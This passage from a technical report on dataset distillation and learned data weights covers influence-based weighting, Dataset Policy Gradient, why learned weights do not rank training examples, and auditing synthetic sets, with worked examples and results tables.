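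When Chen, Du and colleagues applied strong influence guidance throughout sampling, $G_I$ kept falling but accuracy dropped, and some images looked abnormal. They attribute this to overfitting to the small network that supplies the gradients. Restricting guidance to an early stretch of sampling, such as 16 of the 50 steps, mostly avoided the problem because the remaining steps could restore the details. Guidance from the small network still worked well for other architectures. On ImageNette, a ResNet-18 trained on images guided by the small network was more accurate than one trained on images guided by a ResNet-18.

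### Weighting the real images

Gradient matching normally gives every real image the same weight in the average gradient that the synthetic images must reproduce. Deng and colleagues instead weight each real image according to its effect on the distillation objective, and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

Suppose the objective is half the squared distance between the synthetic gradient $g_S$ and the weighted real gradient $g_R=\sum_j w_j\,g_j$. The influence of real image $j$ is then

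$$\mathcal{I}_j = \frac{\partial}{\partial w_j}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|g_S-g_R\|^2 = (g_R-g_S)^\top g_j$$

No Hessian is needed because a real image's weight affects only the quantity to be matched. Some distillation methods train the inner network on real data, so the weight also changes the network's parameters. For those methods, Deng and colleagues add a second term that uses the ordinary influence formula.

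At each iteration, a softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(\mathcal{I}_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathcal{I}_k/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. A very large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal, while a very small one concentrates them on a few images. Accuracy was highest at intermediate values, and larger synthetic sets worked better with more equal weights.

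The sign of this rule is puzzling. A positive influence means that giving an image more weight increases the mismatch, which distillation is supposed to reduce, yet the softmax gives the highest weights to the images with the largest influences. In the three-number model, suppose the synthetic set is the single value 1 and we match average values instead of gradients. The real average is 2, so the influences of the values 0, 1 and 5 are 0, 1 and 5. With $\tau=5$, the printed rule raises the real average to 3.0, further from the synthetic value, while reversing the sign would lower it to 1.2.

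The printed version may well be more sensible. It emphasises what the synthetic set still lacks, here the 5, whereas the reversed rule would shrink the mismatch by moving the target towards what the synthetic set already contains. The examples from CIFAR-10 also fit this interpretation. Among the aeroplane pictures, common airliners scored low, and rarer bombers, fighters and helicopters scored high. But Deng and colleagues describe the high-scoring images as beneficial to the objective, and their own definition implies the opposite. With either sign, the score measures an image's effect on the matching loss, and lowering that loss doesn't guarantee that a network trained on the synthetic images will be more accurate.

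The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Deng and colleagues added influence weights to three existing methods. IDC and PDD are newer and more accurate than the original gradient matching method.

| Method | 10 images per category | With influence weights | 50 images per category | With influence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 44.9% | 52.8% | 53.9% | 61.0% |
| IDC | 67.5% | 68.3% | 74.5% | 74.9% |
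| PDD | 67.9% | 68.8% | 76.5% | 76.9% |

The gains are 7 to 8 points for plain gradient matching but below 1 point for all the stronger methods. Deng and colleagues took the unweighted results from earlier publications instead of rerunning the methods, so small differences in experimental setup could account for some of these gains. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, giving all the images graded weights worked better than discarding the lowest-scoring 10% before distillation, and both worked better than training directly on the highest-scoring real images.

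### Rewarding a language model for its texts

The discreteness of text rules out small adjustments like those for pixels, but reinforcement learning only needs a number that says how good each text is. Thrush and colleagues use the hypergradient with respect to the text's data weight. Their method, Dataset Policy Gradient, trains a language model called the generator to write training data for a second language model, the target model:

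1. Give the generator a batch of prompts and have it write several texts for each. In the experiments, the prompts asked for paraphrases of Wikipedia articles.
2. Train the target model on all the texts, with every data weight set to 1.
3. Differentiate the target loss through this training to obtain one derivative per text.
4. Use each derivative as the reward for that text, with its sign reversed so that helpful texts earn more.
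5. Update the generator to make texts more likely if they earned more than others written for the same prompt.
6. Return the target model to its initial parameters and start again.

Rewarding the generator with the target loss itself, instead of influence, gives only one number for each training run. If the dataset contains a thousand texts, we can't tell from that number which ones helped. Thrush and colleagues estimate that learning from such rewards could take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning for language models.

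### Theorem 3.1 and its conditions

A data weight describes what would happen if an existing text counted slightly more, but training the generator depends on what would happen if it produced such texts more often. Theorem 3.1 concerns the gap between these two effects.

Let $\pi_\phi(x)$ be the probability that a generator with parameters $\phi$ writes text $x$, and let $J(\phi)$ be the expected target loss of a model trained on its texts. Thrush and colleagues replace $J$ with a second function, $J'$. Instead of drawing new texts after a change in the generator, $J'$ keeps the old texts, written with parameters $\phi_0$, and changes their data weights to

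$$w_i = \frac{\pi_\phi(x_i)}{\pi_{\phi_0}(x_i)}$$

If the new generator is twice as likely to write a text, its weight becomes 2. At $\phi=\phi_0$ every weight is 1, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla J'(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i}\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(x_i)\right]$$

where $h$ is again the target loss after training. This is exactly the update that reinforcement learning makes when the reward is $-\partial h/\partial w_i$. Theorem 3.1 then limits how far it can be from the ideal update:

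$$\|\nabla J-\nabla J'\| = O\!\left(\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2}+\sqrt{\eta T}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the target model's step size, $B$ is its batch size and $T$ is the number of training steps. The two functions differ because doubling a text's weight makes individual training steps noisier than doubling how often the text appears, although both have the same average effect on the target model. Large batches and short training with small steps limit the effect of this difference.

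The theorem assumes that the target model trains by plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a smooth, convex loss with bounded gradients. It also assumes that the gradients vary from text to text in every direction of parameter space, and that the target metric and the generator's probabilities change smoothly. The theorem doesn't cover the successful experiments, because they used Adam and a language model's loss isn't convex. Even for SGD, it doesn't give a definite number, because unknown constants multiply both of its terms. Without those constants, the terms are about 0.005 and 0.22 for the SGD settings from one experiment (a step size of 0.000512, 96 steps and batches of 1,024 texts).

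### From a QR code to a new language

The first experiments tested how precisely generated text can control a model's parameters. The generator was the smallest instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters, and the target model was GPT-2. To embed a QR code, Thrush and colleagues chose a 21 × 21 patch of the matrix that converts GPT-2's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Each of the 441 entries represented one pixel, and the target loss was low if training raised the entries for one colour and lowered those for the other. Each update of the generator used 98,304 paraphrases and 96 training steps of GPT-2. After 200 updates, the signs of the changes in the entries formed a code that a phone could scan.

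They ran this experiment only once because of the compute it required. In a smaller version, with a 6 × 7 picture of the number 67, they compared hypergradients computed through 1, 8 or 96 steps of training. They tested every generator by training GPT-2 for 96 steps. Only the version that used Adam and 96 steps reproduced every pixel, and it needed a second attempt with a different sample of articles. The generated texts still looked like paraphrases of Wikipedia, with some odd phrases, and reading them did not reveal the picture.

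The third target was a smaller norm for the whole matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Again, only Adam clearly reduced it, though not by much. Differentiating through a single step helped at first but soon stopped helping. This time the texts became unreadable, and by the end they were mostly unrelated words and fragments of code.

The remaining experiments tested whether the generator could discover an interpretable strategy. The target loss was the loss on a set of stories in German, Spanish, French or Italian, and the target model was another copy of Llama 3.2. The prompts were in English and never mentioned translation. With Adam, the generator learned to write in the right language in all four cases. In the Spanish run, it began writing stories instead of encyclopaedia entries before it began writing in Spanish.

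Simpler rewards failed. When the generator was rewarded for a language classifier's confidence that its text was Spanish, it briefly produced something like a Spanish article and then repeated the same few words endlessly. Such text scores well on the classifier but teaches the target model little about Spanish stories, so a reward based on the effect of training on the text is harder to exploit this way.

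The last target was the loss on an arbitrary 32-character identifier. The generator had no realistic chance of writing it by accident, but partly correct strings also lower the loss and so can earn a reward. After 109 updates, the generator produced rows of zeros separated by hyphens, roughly in the format of an identifier. Fifty updates later, many of the characters were right, and after another fifty it wrote the whole identifier correctly.

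### Why Adam worked better than SGD

In these experiments, hypergradients through Adam worked much better than those through SGD, even though Thrush and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for SGD. For the language and identifier targets, they differentiated through just one training step, so the difference can't be due to differentiating through more steps.

With one step of SGD, the reward for a text is the dot product of its gradient and the target gradient, as in GLISTER. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient. If $g_p$ is the combined gradient of the batch for parameter $p$, the first step moves that parameter by approximately

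$$-\eta\,\frac{g_p}{\sqrt{g_p^2+\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. For most values of $g_p$ this is close to $\eta$ or $-\eta$, so only the sign of the combined gradient matters. Differentiating with respect to the weight of text $i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\sum_p \frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta_p}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{(g_p^2+\epsilon)^{3/2}}\cdot g_{i,p}$$

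in which $g_{i,p}$ is the text's own contribution to the gradient for that parameter. The middle factor is absent for SGD. It is largest when $g_p$ is zero and about a thousand times smaller when $g_p$ is ten times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A text therefore earns most of its reward from parameters on which the rest of the batch nearly cancels out, where a small extra pull can still change the direction of the step. This fits the QR code task particularly well, since each pixel depends only on the direction in which a parameter moves. Whether it also explains the success with languages is less certain, because Thrush and colleagues didn't test the factor separately.

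SGD did better on languages than expected from its generated texts. Thrush and colleagues also trained fresh copies of the target model on 10 million tokens from each generator, all with Adam. The table shows their perplexity on unseen stories. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
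| Original generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Generator trained through SGD | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Generator trained through Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Real stories in the target language | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The generator trained through SGD never learned to write in the target languages, yet its texts cut perplexity by a quarter to three quarters. It may have learned something about the style of the stories, as the Adam version did before it switched to Spanish. The Adam version's texts also helped the base version of Llama 3.2, which was not used to train the generator. Llama's perplexity in Spanish fell from 163.0 to 20.2.

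## Why a learned summary does not rank the training data

A large learned weight does not necessarily mark an important example, even though the optimiser that learns the weights follows influence at every step and influence measures how an example affects the target loss. For Ivanova and Ablin, the appeal of reweighting is that it would ideally learn the importance of each training example automatically. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, likewise define weights for pretraining texts so that texts that do more to lower the loss on later tasks get higher weights.

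Both premises are true, as long as the second refers to small changes in weight. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a learned weight is not itself an influence. After $K$ gradient steps, if no weight has reached zero, it is the initial weight minus a running total of influences:

$$w_i^{(K)} = w_i^{(0)} - \eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i}\big(w^{(k)}\big)$$

Each term comes from different weights, and so from a different trained model. Some methods don't record the size of each influence. Driss and colleagues used fixed updates of 0.1, so if a weight rises from 1 to 1.6 over ten updates, we can infer only that the derivative was favourable eight times and unfavourable twice.

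### Influence at the optimum

Suppose that the weights $w$ minimise the target loss $h(w)$ and that no weight may be negative. If $w_i$ is above zero, we can raise or lower it slightly. A negative derivative would mean that raising it lowers the loss, and a positive one would mean that lowering it does. Neither is possible at a minimum, so the derivative is zero. If $w_i$ is already zero, we can only raise it, so the derivative can be zero or positive:

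$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i} = 0 \;\text{ if } w_i>0, \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i} \ge 0 \;\text{ if } w_i=0$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem, and they hold at every local minimum where $h$ is differentiable. Every example in the support therefore has zero influence.

If the target in the three-number model is 6, the best choice is to put all the weight on the 5, because no weighted average of 0, 1 and 5 can exceed 5. With a weight of 1 on the 5, $\theta$ is 5, the slope of the target loss is −1 and the Hessian is 1, so the influence of a value $y$ is $5-y$. The unused values 0 and 1 have influences of 5 and 4, while the 5 has an influence of 0, even though removing it would leave nothing to train on.

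Many methods also fix the sum of the weights, so raising one weight means lowering others. At the optimum, all examples in the support then have the same influence, and no unused example has a lower one. Ivanova and Ablin prove that equal influence on the support also defines a resting point of mirror descent. If the training loss has no separate penalty on the parameters, the shared value is again zero, because rescaling the weights doesn't change the trained model. An upper limit on each weight makes influence slightly more informative, because an example at its limit can have a lower influence than the rest, which means that the optimiser would raise its weight further without the limit.

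Gu and colleagues discuss such ties in their own method. Several texts can share the best score at the optimum. With the model's parameters held fixed, many ways of dividing the weight among those texts satisfy the optimality condition, including weighting them all equally or putting all the weight on one.

Statisticians have long known the same result in experimental design. A D-optimal design chooses measurements to minimize the joint uncertainty about a model's parameters. According to the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) presents, a design is D-optimal exactly when the scaled variance of the model's predictions never exceeds the number of parameters. The variance then equals that number at every point where the design takes measurements. To fit a straight line on the interval from −1 to 1, the D-optimal design takes half the measurements at each end. The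 scaled variance at $x$ is then $1+x^2$, which equals 2, the number of parameters, only at the two ends. *Optimal discrimination designs for semi-parametric models* (2016) notes that other convex design criteria have theorems of the same form. The tie between measurement points can be used to test whether a design is optimal, but not to rank the measurements.

### When weights do rank the data

Equal influence at the optimum doesn't always prevent the weights themselves from ranking the data. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, study how to divide a language model's training data among domains such as health and games. They train many small models on different mixtures and use regression to estimate a value $\beta_k$ for each domain. Then they choose the shares $\pi_k$ that maximise

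$$\sum_k \beta_k\,\frac{\pi_k^{1-r}-1}{1-r}$$

where $r$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the returns to a domain diminish. (At $r=1$, the fraction becomes $\ln\pi_k$.) If $r$ is above zero and the domains with positive values have enough data to fill the budget, the best mixture is unique:

$$\pi_k = \min\!\big(u_k,\,(\beta_k/\omega)^{1/r}\big)$$

for those domains, and zero for the others. The cap $u_k$ limits how often a domain's data can repeat, and $\omega$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that three domains have values of 2, 1 and −3, that $r$ is 1 and that no cap matters. The shares are then 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The first two domains have the same marginal return, since $2/(2/3)$ and $1/(1/3)$ are both 3, but their shares still rank them correctly. *CausalMix* (2026) derives the same proportional rule for logarithmic returns.

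This works because each domain's return depends only on its own share. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar assumption to show that the best mixture never leaves out a domain with a higher marginal return than the domains it uses. The assumption is more plausible for broad domains than for individual examples. In the three-number model, for example, the value of the 5 depends heavily on the 0's weight.

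Even when the assumption holds, a domain can have positive value and still get a zero share. With $r=0$, the first domain in the example gets the whole budget, although the second has positive value. When Baniecki and colleagues optimised 24 topics for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they first put the data into four topics, including health and food. Switching to logarithmic returns added four more, including games and fashion, without changing the estimated values. The weight of a topic at its cap can also mislead. The cap is a multiple of the topic's natural share of the corpus, so the weight reflects how much text there is on the topic. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) shows that the best shares also change with the scale of training, so even a valid ranking may only apply to runs of a particular size.

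### Many weightings are equally good

When examples interact, the optimum often isn't unique. If the target in the three-number model is again 1, the weights (0, 1, 0), (4, 0, 1) and (4, 7, 1) on the values 0, 1 and 5 all put $\theta$ at 1. The table gives the target loss after removing each value and retraining with the remaining weights.

| Weights on 0, 1 and 5 | Without the 0 | Without the 1 | Without the 5 |
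|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | No data left | 0 |
| (4, 0, 1) | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (4, 7, 1) | 0.125 | 0 | 0.066 |

In the third set of weights, the 1 has the largest weight, but it is the only value we can remove without raising the target loss. All three sets give a target loss of zero, and every influence is zero at each of them. The target loss is zero whenever the 0 has four times the weight of the 5, whatever the weight of the 1, provided that at least one value has a positive weight.

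A convex model's parameters minimize the weighted training loss when the examples' weighted gradients add up to zero, or to a fixed vector if there is a penalty. This gives one linear equation in the example weights for each parameter. Koh and Liang's digit classifier has 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters, so the example weights can change slightly in at least 47,160 independent directions without changing the trained model. Large neural networks often have more parameters than examples, so this count doesn't apply to them. But if a network can fit every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero at that solution, so the solution remains a minimum for any positive example weights.

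Synthetic sets can vary even more. The pairs (1, 1) and (−99, 101) both average 1, so both train the small model perfectly, but we can't tell from either pair which of the real values mattered.

### The algorithm chooses among the optima

The solution can depend on the initial weights. If hypergradient descent starts from equal weights and takes small steps, training example 0 ends up with the largest weight. If it starts from weights of 1, 3 and 1, training example 1 keeps the largest weight. Both runs reduce the target loss to zero.

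Vicol and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified problem in which both losses are quadratic. If the inner model restarts from zero at every outer step and the hypergradient is exact, the optimiser finds the solution closest to its starting point. Their assumptions fit learned labels better than data weights, because a weight multiplies an example's loss, which complicates the problem.

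The approximation to the inverse Hessian can also change the learned data. When the Hessian has no inverse, the equation for $d\theta^*/dw_i$ has many solutions, and Vicol and colleagues call a hypergradient exact if it uses the smallest one. To test cruder approximations, they had an optimiser adjust the labels of 13 synthetic points, with fixed inputs, so that a regression curve fitted to them passed through a single real point. Many sets of labels achieve this. All the approximations reached valid solutions, but a short Neumann series led to larger labels than a long one, because it mostly ignored low-curvature directions.

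### When the model remembers earlier data

A warm start continues training from the current parameters after each outer step, so the model may depend on data that is no longer in the summary.

For example, a model might predict $ax_1+bx_2$, with parameters $a$ and $b$ that both start at 0 and have a target value of 1. Training on a synthetic example with inputs (1, 0) and label 1 moves $a$ to 1. If the optimiser then changes the inputs to (0, 1), further training moves $b$ to 1 and leaves $a$ unchanged, so both parameters reach their targets. But a new model trained only on the final synthetic example would have $a=0$ and $b=1$, because the example that trained $a$ is gone.

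Vicol and colleagues found the same effect in a classification problem with two classes arranged as concentric rings. They gave the optimiser one synthetic point per class. Under a warm start, the points moved along the boundary between the rings, and the network learned from the whole path. It did nearly as well as a network trained on the real data. When they trained new networks on pairs of points from along the path, none of the pairs was enough.

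They then distilled 10,000 MNIST digits into one image for a linear classifier. The image and its soft label together had 794 adjustable numbers. The table shows accuracy on the original data for MNIST and two harder image collections.

| Dataset | Synthetic images | Cold start | Warm start | Warm start, then retraining on the final images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 30.7% | 90.8% | 12.9% |
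| MNIST | 10 | 89.1% | 97.5% | 17.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 1 | 33.2% | 88.2% | 7.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 17.6% | 50.3% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 46.9% | 59.8% | 8.9% |

With one MNIST image, the warm-started classifier learned all ten digits because the soft label kept changing during training. Under a cold start, the label soon settled on a mixture of three digits. A new classifier trained on the final warm-started image did little better than guessing. Studying that image to find out what made the first classifier accurate would show only the last moment of its training.

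### Fast weight updates leave few examples

A warm start can lead to poor data weights even if the training loss has a single minimum. Ivanova and Ablin show that when the data weights change much faster than the parameters, most of the data weights tend to fall to zero.

The mechanism is easiest to see if the parameters don't move at all. Suppose that the weights in the three-number model start at 1/3 each and always add up to 1, so $\theta$ starts at 2 and the Hessian is always 1. With a target of 1, the influences of the values 0, 1 and 5 are −2, −1 and +3. They stay the same as long as $\theta$ does, so after $k$ steps of mirror descent the weights are proportional to

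$$\exp\!\Big(-\eta k\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i}\Big)$$

With a step size of 1, the weights are 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005 after one step. After five steps, the 0 has more than 99% of the weight. Training on the 0 alone gives a target loss of 0.5, no better than equal weights. If we had retrained the model after the first step, $\theta$ would have fallen to 0.29 and the new influences would have favoured the 5. (The printed proposition has the example with the largest influence win, but the formula in its proof gives the smallest, as in this example.)

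Examples generally have different Hessians, so their influences change slightly as the weights change. Ivanova and Ablin prove that with frozen parameters, the weights can usually settle only where the support is no larger than the number of parameters. When the weights settle, every example in the support must have the same influence, and a model with fewer parameters than examples in the support usually can't satisfy all of those equations. The result assumes that the target loss still has a nonzero gradient, and it doesn't guarantee that the weights settle. In some simulations, the weights kept oscillating. The limit has no effect on a network with more parameters than examples.

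Ivanova and Ablin returned to their two-cluster regression problem, using ordinary gradient descent on transformed weights instead of mirror descent. The weights still became sparse. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the weights correctly separated the relevant cluster from the other one, and a model retrained with them would have done well. But the model's parameters adapted more slowly than the weights, and by the time they had caught up, only a few examples had much weight.

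A second experiment used 8,000 MNIST images, about 90% of them with wrong labels, and a clean target set. The results depended on the ratio of the weights' learning rate to the parameters'. At very low ratios, the weights had barely moved after 12,000 steps and accuracy was around 10%. At ratios from 0.1 to 100, the weights picked out the correctly labelled images, and the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on those. At much higher ratios, accuracy fell and the weights became extremely sparse, until a single image had all the weight. The model was still much better than one trained on that image alone, because it had learned from the others earlier.

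In the middle range, the learned weights separated correct labels from incorrect ones, which shows that such weights can contain information about the data. But this is an easier task than ranking the correctly labelled examples. At the highest ratios, a weight of zero gave very little information, because nearly all the correctly labelled images also had a weight of zero.

### What can restore some meaning

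The simplest remedy for sparse weights is to update them slowly. Ivanova and Ablin prove that if the parameters move fast enough to keep up, the weights follow the true hypergradient. But in the MNIST experiment, a ratio of 0.1 took about 1,000 times as long to converge as a ratio of 100. *Sharper Analysis of Single-Loop Methods for Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses a similar test with 20% wrong labels and sets the learning rate for the weights to a fiftieth of the model's. Slow updates still don't make the optimum unique.

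Regularisation can. Suppose that we penalise weights for moving away from 1 by adding $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i(w_i-1)^2$ to the target loss. At the new optimum, every positive weight satisfies

$$w_i = 1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i}$$

so the weights now rank the examples in the support exactly by their influence. In the three-number model with $\gamma=1$ and a target of 1, the best weights are about 1.17, 1.04 and 0.53, and the influences are −0.17, −0.04 and +0.47. The target loss is 0.06, higher than the zero we could reach without the penalty. The optimum is sure to be unique only if the penalty is strong enough to make the combined objective convex. A very strong penalty keeps all the weights close to 1, and their order is then the same as in a single round of influence scores. Even so, the ranking only describes small changes around the final weights.

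A penalty on the model's parameters solves a different problem. It can give the training loss a single minimum. Vicol and colleagues show that a warm start then gives the same result as a cold start, if training runs until it converges. Training always ends at the same parameters, so they don't depend on earlier synthetic data.

Gu and colleagues avoid many of these difficulties by updating the weights only once. They start from equal weights, train a small language model, and change each text's weight in proportion to its influence on the downstream loss, summed over training. This ranks the texts by their influence at equal weights, except for those whose weights fall to zero. They repeat this from several checkpoints and average the results. Pretraining a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the selected text was about twice as fast. The weights have a clear meaning but the same limitations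 as any single round of scores.

Repeating the whole optimisation from different initial weights and random seeds can show which features of the solution are stable. In the three-number model, the 0 would have four times the weight of the 5 in every perfect run that used them, while the weight of the 1 would vary, so the data and the target determine that ratio but not the weight of the 1. If the runs shared the same initial weights, they might agree only for that reason. When the training loss is convex and every run ends at the same parameters, averaging the weights across runs is safe, because the average weights also produce those parameters.

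Another option is to calculate each weight from features of the example, as Driss and colleagues did with text embeddings. The weighting function in *Meta Additive Model* (2026) uses only the example's training loss and is learned from a small set of clean data. Such rules give similar examples similar weights and leave much less freedom to fit noise. But the form of the rule may determine the ranking. In the three-number model, the weights $\exp(-ay)$ reach the target of 1 when $a$ is 0.277, and give the 0 the largest weight. The weights $\exp(-a(y-1)^2)$ also reach it, when $a$ is 0.092, but give the 1 the largest weight. A rule that uses only the training loss has to give a mislabelled example and a rare but correct one the same weight if their losses are equal.

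Training a new model from scratch on the final summary tests whether the summary itself produces the performance. The final images from Vicol and colleagues' warm-started runs failed this test, but Driss and colleagues' weights passed it, even with larger models. Using a cold start throughout the optimisation makes this test part of the method but takes more compute. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) reports that a warm start makes the optimisation smoother. Neither a cold start nor a warm start makes the summary unique or ranks its contents.

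A summary can pass the retraining test and still be specific to one training procedure. If we train the one-parameter model for a single step of size 0.5 from $\theta=0$, the best synthetic value is 2, which puts $\theta$ at the target of 1. A second step takes $\theta$ to 1.5, and training to convergence takes it to 2. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for linear inner problems with a quadratic outer loss. If the outer variables have enough freedom, they adapt to the exact number of inner steps, and changing that number afterwards can't reduce the loss on the data used to fit them. A developer who plans to train for longer, or with a different optimiser, should therefore repeat the retraining test under those conditions too.

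## Reading and auditing a learned summary

Retraining shows whether a learned summary works. An auditor may also want to know what a model learns from it, which real data shaped it, and what it hides or leaks. Suppose a single synthetic value summarises the training values 0, 1 and 5. The best choice is their mean, 2, and a model trained on it predicts 2. The 5 affected that choice most, although nothing in the summary looks like a 5. Anyone who knows that there were three values, including 0 and 1, can work out from the 2 that the third was 5.

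### What each synthetic image teaches

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, studied sets of 100 synthetic images, ten for each CIFAR-10 category. They removed one image, retrained a small convolutional network on the other 99, and recorded how the loss changed on every test image. They call this change influence, but in this report's terms it is a leave-one-out effect. Each retraining took only 300 steps, so they could measure the effects instead of estimating them. They did this for four distillation methods: unrolling, gradient matching, trajectory matching and distribution matching.

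Repeating the measurement with another random seed gave much the same effects. Leave-one-out tests on large real datasets are usually far noisier, probably because removing one of 5,000 images in a category is a much smaller change than removing one of ten. The effects also stayed fairly similar when 100 real images replaced the other 99 synthetic ones, so an image's effect doesn't depend entirely on the other images in the training set.

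Yang and colleagues used the features of a trained network to measure how visually similar each synthetic image was to the test images, and found that similarity correlated only very weakly with these effects. The test images that a synthetic image affected most were easier to interpret. For one synthetic car, the two most affected test images were both orange cars.

To look for such patterns systematically, they used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to describe the objects and backgrounds in the test images. They then checked whether the test images that a synthetic image affected most shared a particular attribute. Two of the unrolled images and one of the trajectory-matched images had unusually large effects on yellow cars. Other unrolled images had unusually large effects on cars in parking lots, planes on the ground or birds in a blue sky.

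The yellow-car result is suggestive, but the test was lenient. The researchers chose their list of attributes by looking at the images with the largest effects. With 100 synthetic images and many attributes, some pairs will also match by chance. The result would be more convincing if they had found the attributes on half of the test images and checked them on the other half. The researchers also note that networks trained on the unrolled images recognised yellow cars better than those trained on distribution-matched images. But the unrolled set gave better accuracy overall, so that difference may not come from the two yellow-car images.

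### Early training and larger sets

A network trained on synthetic images makes different mistakes from one trained on a small sample of real images, even if the two are equally accurate. Yang and colleagues found that the predictions of the network trained on synthetic images agree more with those of a network trained on all the real data but stopped early. The best-matching stopping points ranged from 35 training steps for gradient matching to 130 for unrolling. The resemblance also held on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and for two newer distillation methods.

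A second experiment supports this. A network training on real data stopped improving on the synthetic images after about 150 steps, while its accuracy on real test images kept rising. The synthetic set seems to lack whatever the network learned after that point.

Later work suggests that this describes small synthetic sets better than large ones. Matching later parts of training begins to help as the set grows. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, cite a set of 1,000 images per category that gave 85.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 84.8% from the full dataset. Yang and colleagues also found that fifty images per category reflected a later stage of training than one did. However, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, found that trajectory-matched sets contained little information about deliberately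 mislabelled images. They attribute this to the methods' focus on early and middle training, before a network has memorised such images.

Synthetic images also don't mix well with real ones. When Yang and colleagues added between 2 and 50 real images per category to the ten synthetic ones, accuracy often fell. One likely reason is that the optimiser tunes the synthetic images as a complete set. In the three-number model, the synthetic pair −40 and 42 puts $\theta$ at the target of 1, and adding a real 5 moves it to 2.33. Synthetic images can also contain pixel values outside the normal range, and forcing the unrolled images back into that range cut accuracy from 58% to 44%.

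### How a real example shifts the summary

To find out which real photographs shaped a synthetic image, we need to know how a real example affects the summary. Knowing that a network learns about yellow cars from the synthetic image doesn't tell us this.

Let $s$ be the content of the synthetic set, and let $v_j$ be the weight of real example $j$ in the outer loss:

$$G(s,v)=\sum_j v_j\,\ell(z_j;\theta^*(s))$$

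The derivation of the influence formula also works here, with the summary in place of the parameters. The gradient of $G$ with respect to $s$ stays at zero at the best $s$, so differentiating it with respect to $v_j$ gives

$$\nabla_s\,\ell(z_j;\theta^*(s)) + \nabla_s^2 G\;\frac{ds}{dv_j} = 0$$

and therefore

$$\frac{ds}{dv_j} = -\big(\nabla_s^2 G\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_s\,\ell(z_j;\theta^*(s))$$

If one synthetic value summarises 0, 1 and 5, then $s=2$, the curvature of $G$ is 3, and the slopes for the three real values are 2, 1 and −3. The sensitivities are −0.667, −0.333 and +1. More weight on the 5 raises the synthetic value, and more weight on the 0 or the 1 lowers it. The signs show only the direction of movement, so a positive sensitivity doesn't mean that an example is harmful. As with influence, the formula is less accurate for complete removals.

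These numbers match the influences at equal weights in the earlier table, where the slope of the target loss was 1. There is a general reason for this. Let $J$ be the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to the synthetic data, and let $H$ be the Hessian of the loss on the real data. If the synthetic set puts the model exactly at the minimum of that loss, then $\nabla_s^2 G = J^\top H J$, and the effect of a real example on the trained model is

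$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dv_j} = -J\,\big(J^\top H J\big)^{-1}J^\top\,\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta^*)$$

When $J$ is invertible, it cancels, leaving $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta^*)$, the ordinary influence on the parameters. So a summary that can move the parameters in every direction preserves the influence of each real example, while a summary with less freedom preserves only part of it.

The calculation is difficult for a real network. One hundred CIFAR-10 images contain 307,200 numbers, so $\nabla_s^2 G$ has about 94 billion entries, each of which depends on how training responds to the images. The methods for approximating an inverse Hessian apply here too. This Hessian often has no inverse because many synthetic sets are equally good, but an auditor can still ask how a real example affects the model trained on the summary.

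The sensitivity also differs from the scores Deng and colleagues use to weight real images, which measure the change in the distillation objective with the synthetic set held fixed. If we match averages in the small model, those scores are all zero at $s=2$ because the match is perfect.

The formula leaves out the starting point of the optimisation, which can matter far more than everything else. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, worked out where distribution matching ends up if the features are linear and the synthetic images start as copies of real ones. Every image moves by the same amount:

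$$s_i = x_i + \bar{x}_{\text{real}} - \bar{x}_{\text{start}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the real image that synthetic image $i$ started from, and the other two terms are the average of all the real images and the average of the starting images. In the small model, starting from 0 and 5 gives −0.5 and 4.5.

Suppose a category has 5,000 real images and 50 synthetic ones. Changing a pixel by 1 in a real image that was not a starting image changes the same pixel by 0.0002 in each synthetic image. If the real image was a starting image, the pixel changes by 0.98 in the synthetic image that started from it, nearly 5,000 times as much.

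### Using a synthetic set to trace a model's behaviour

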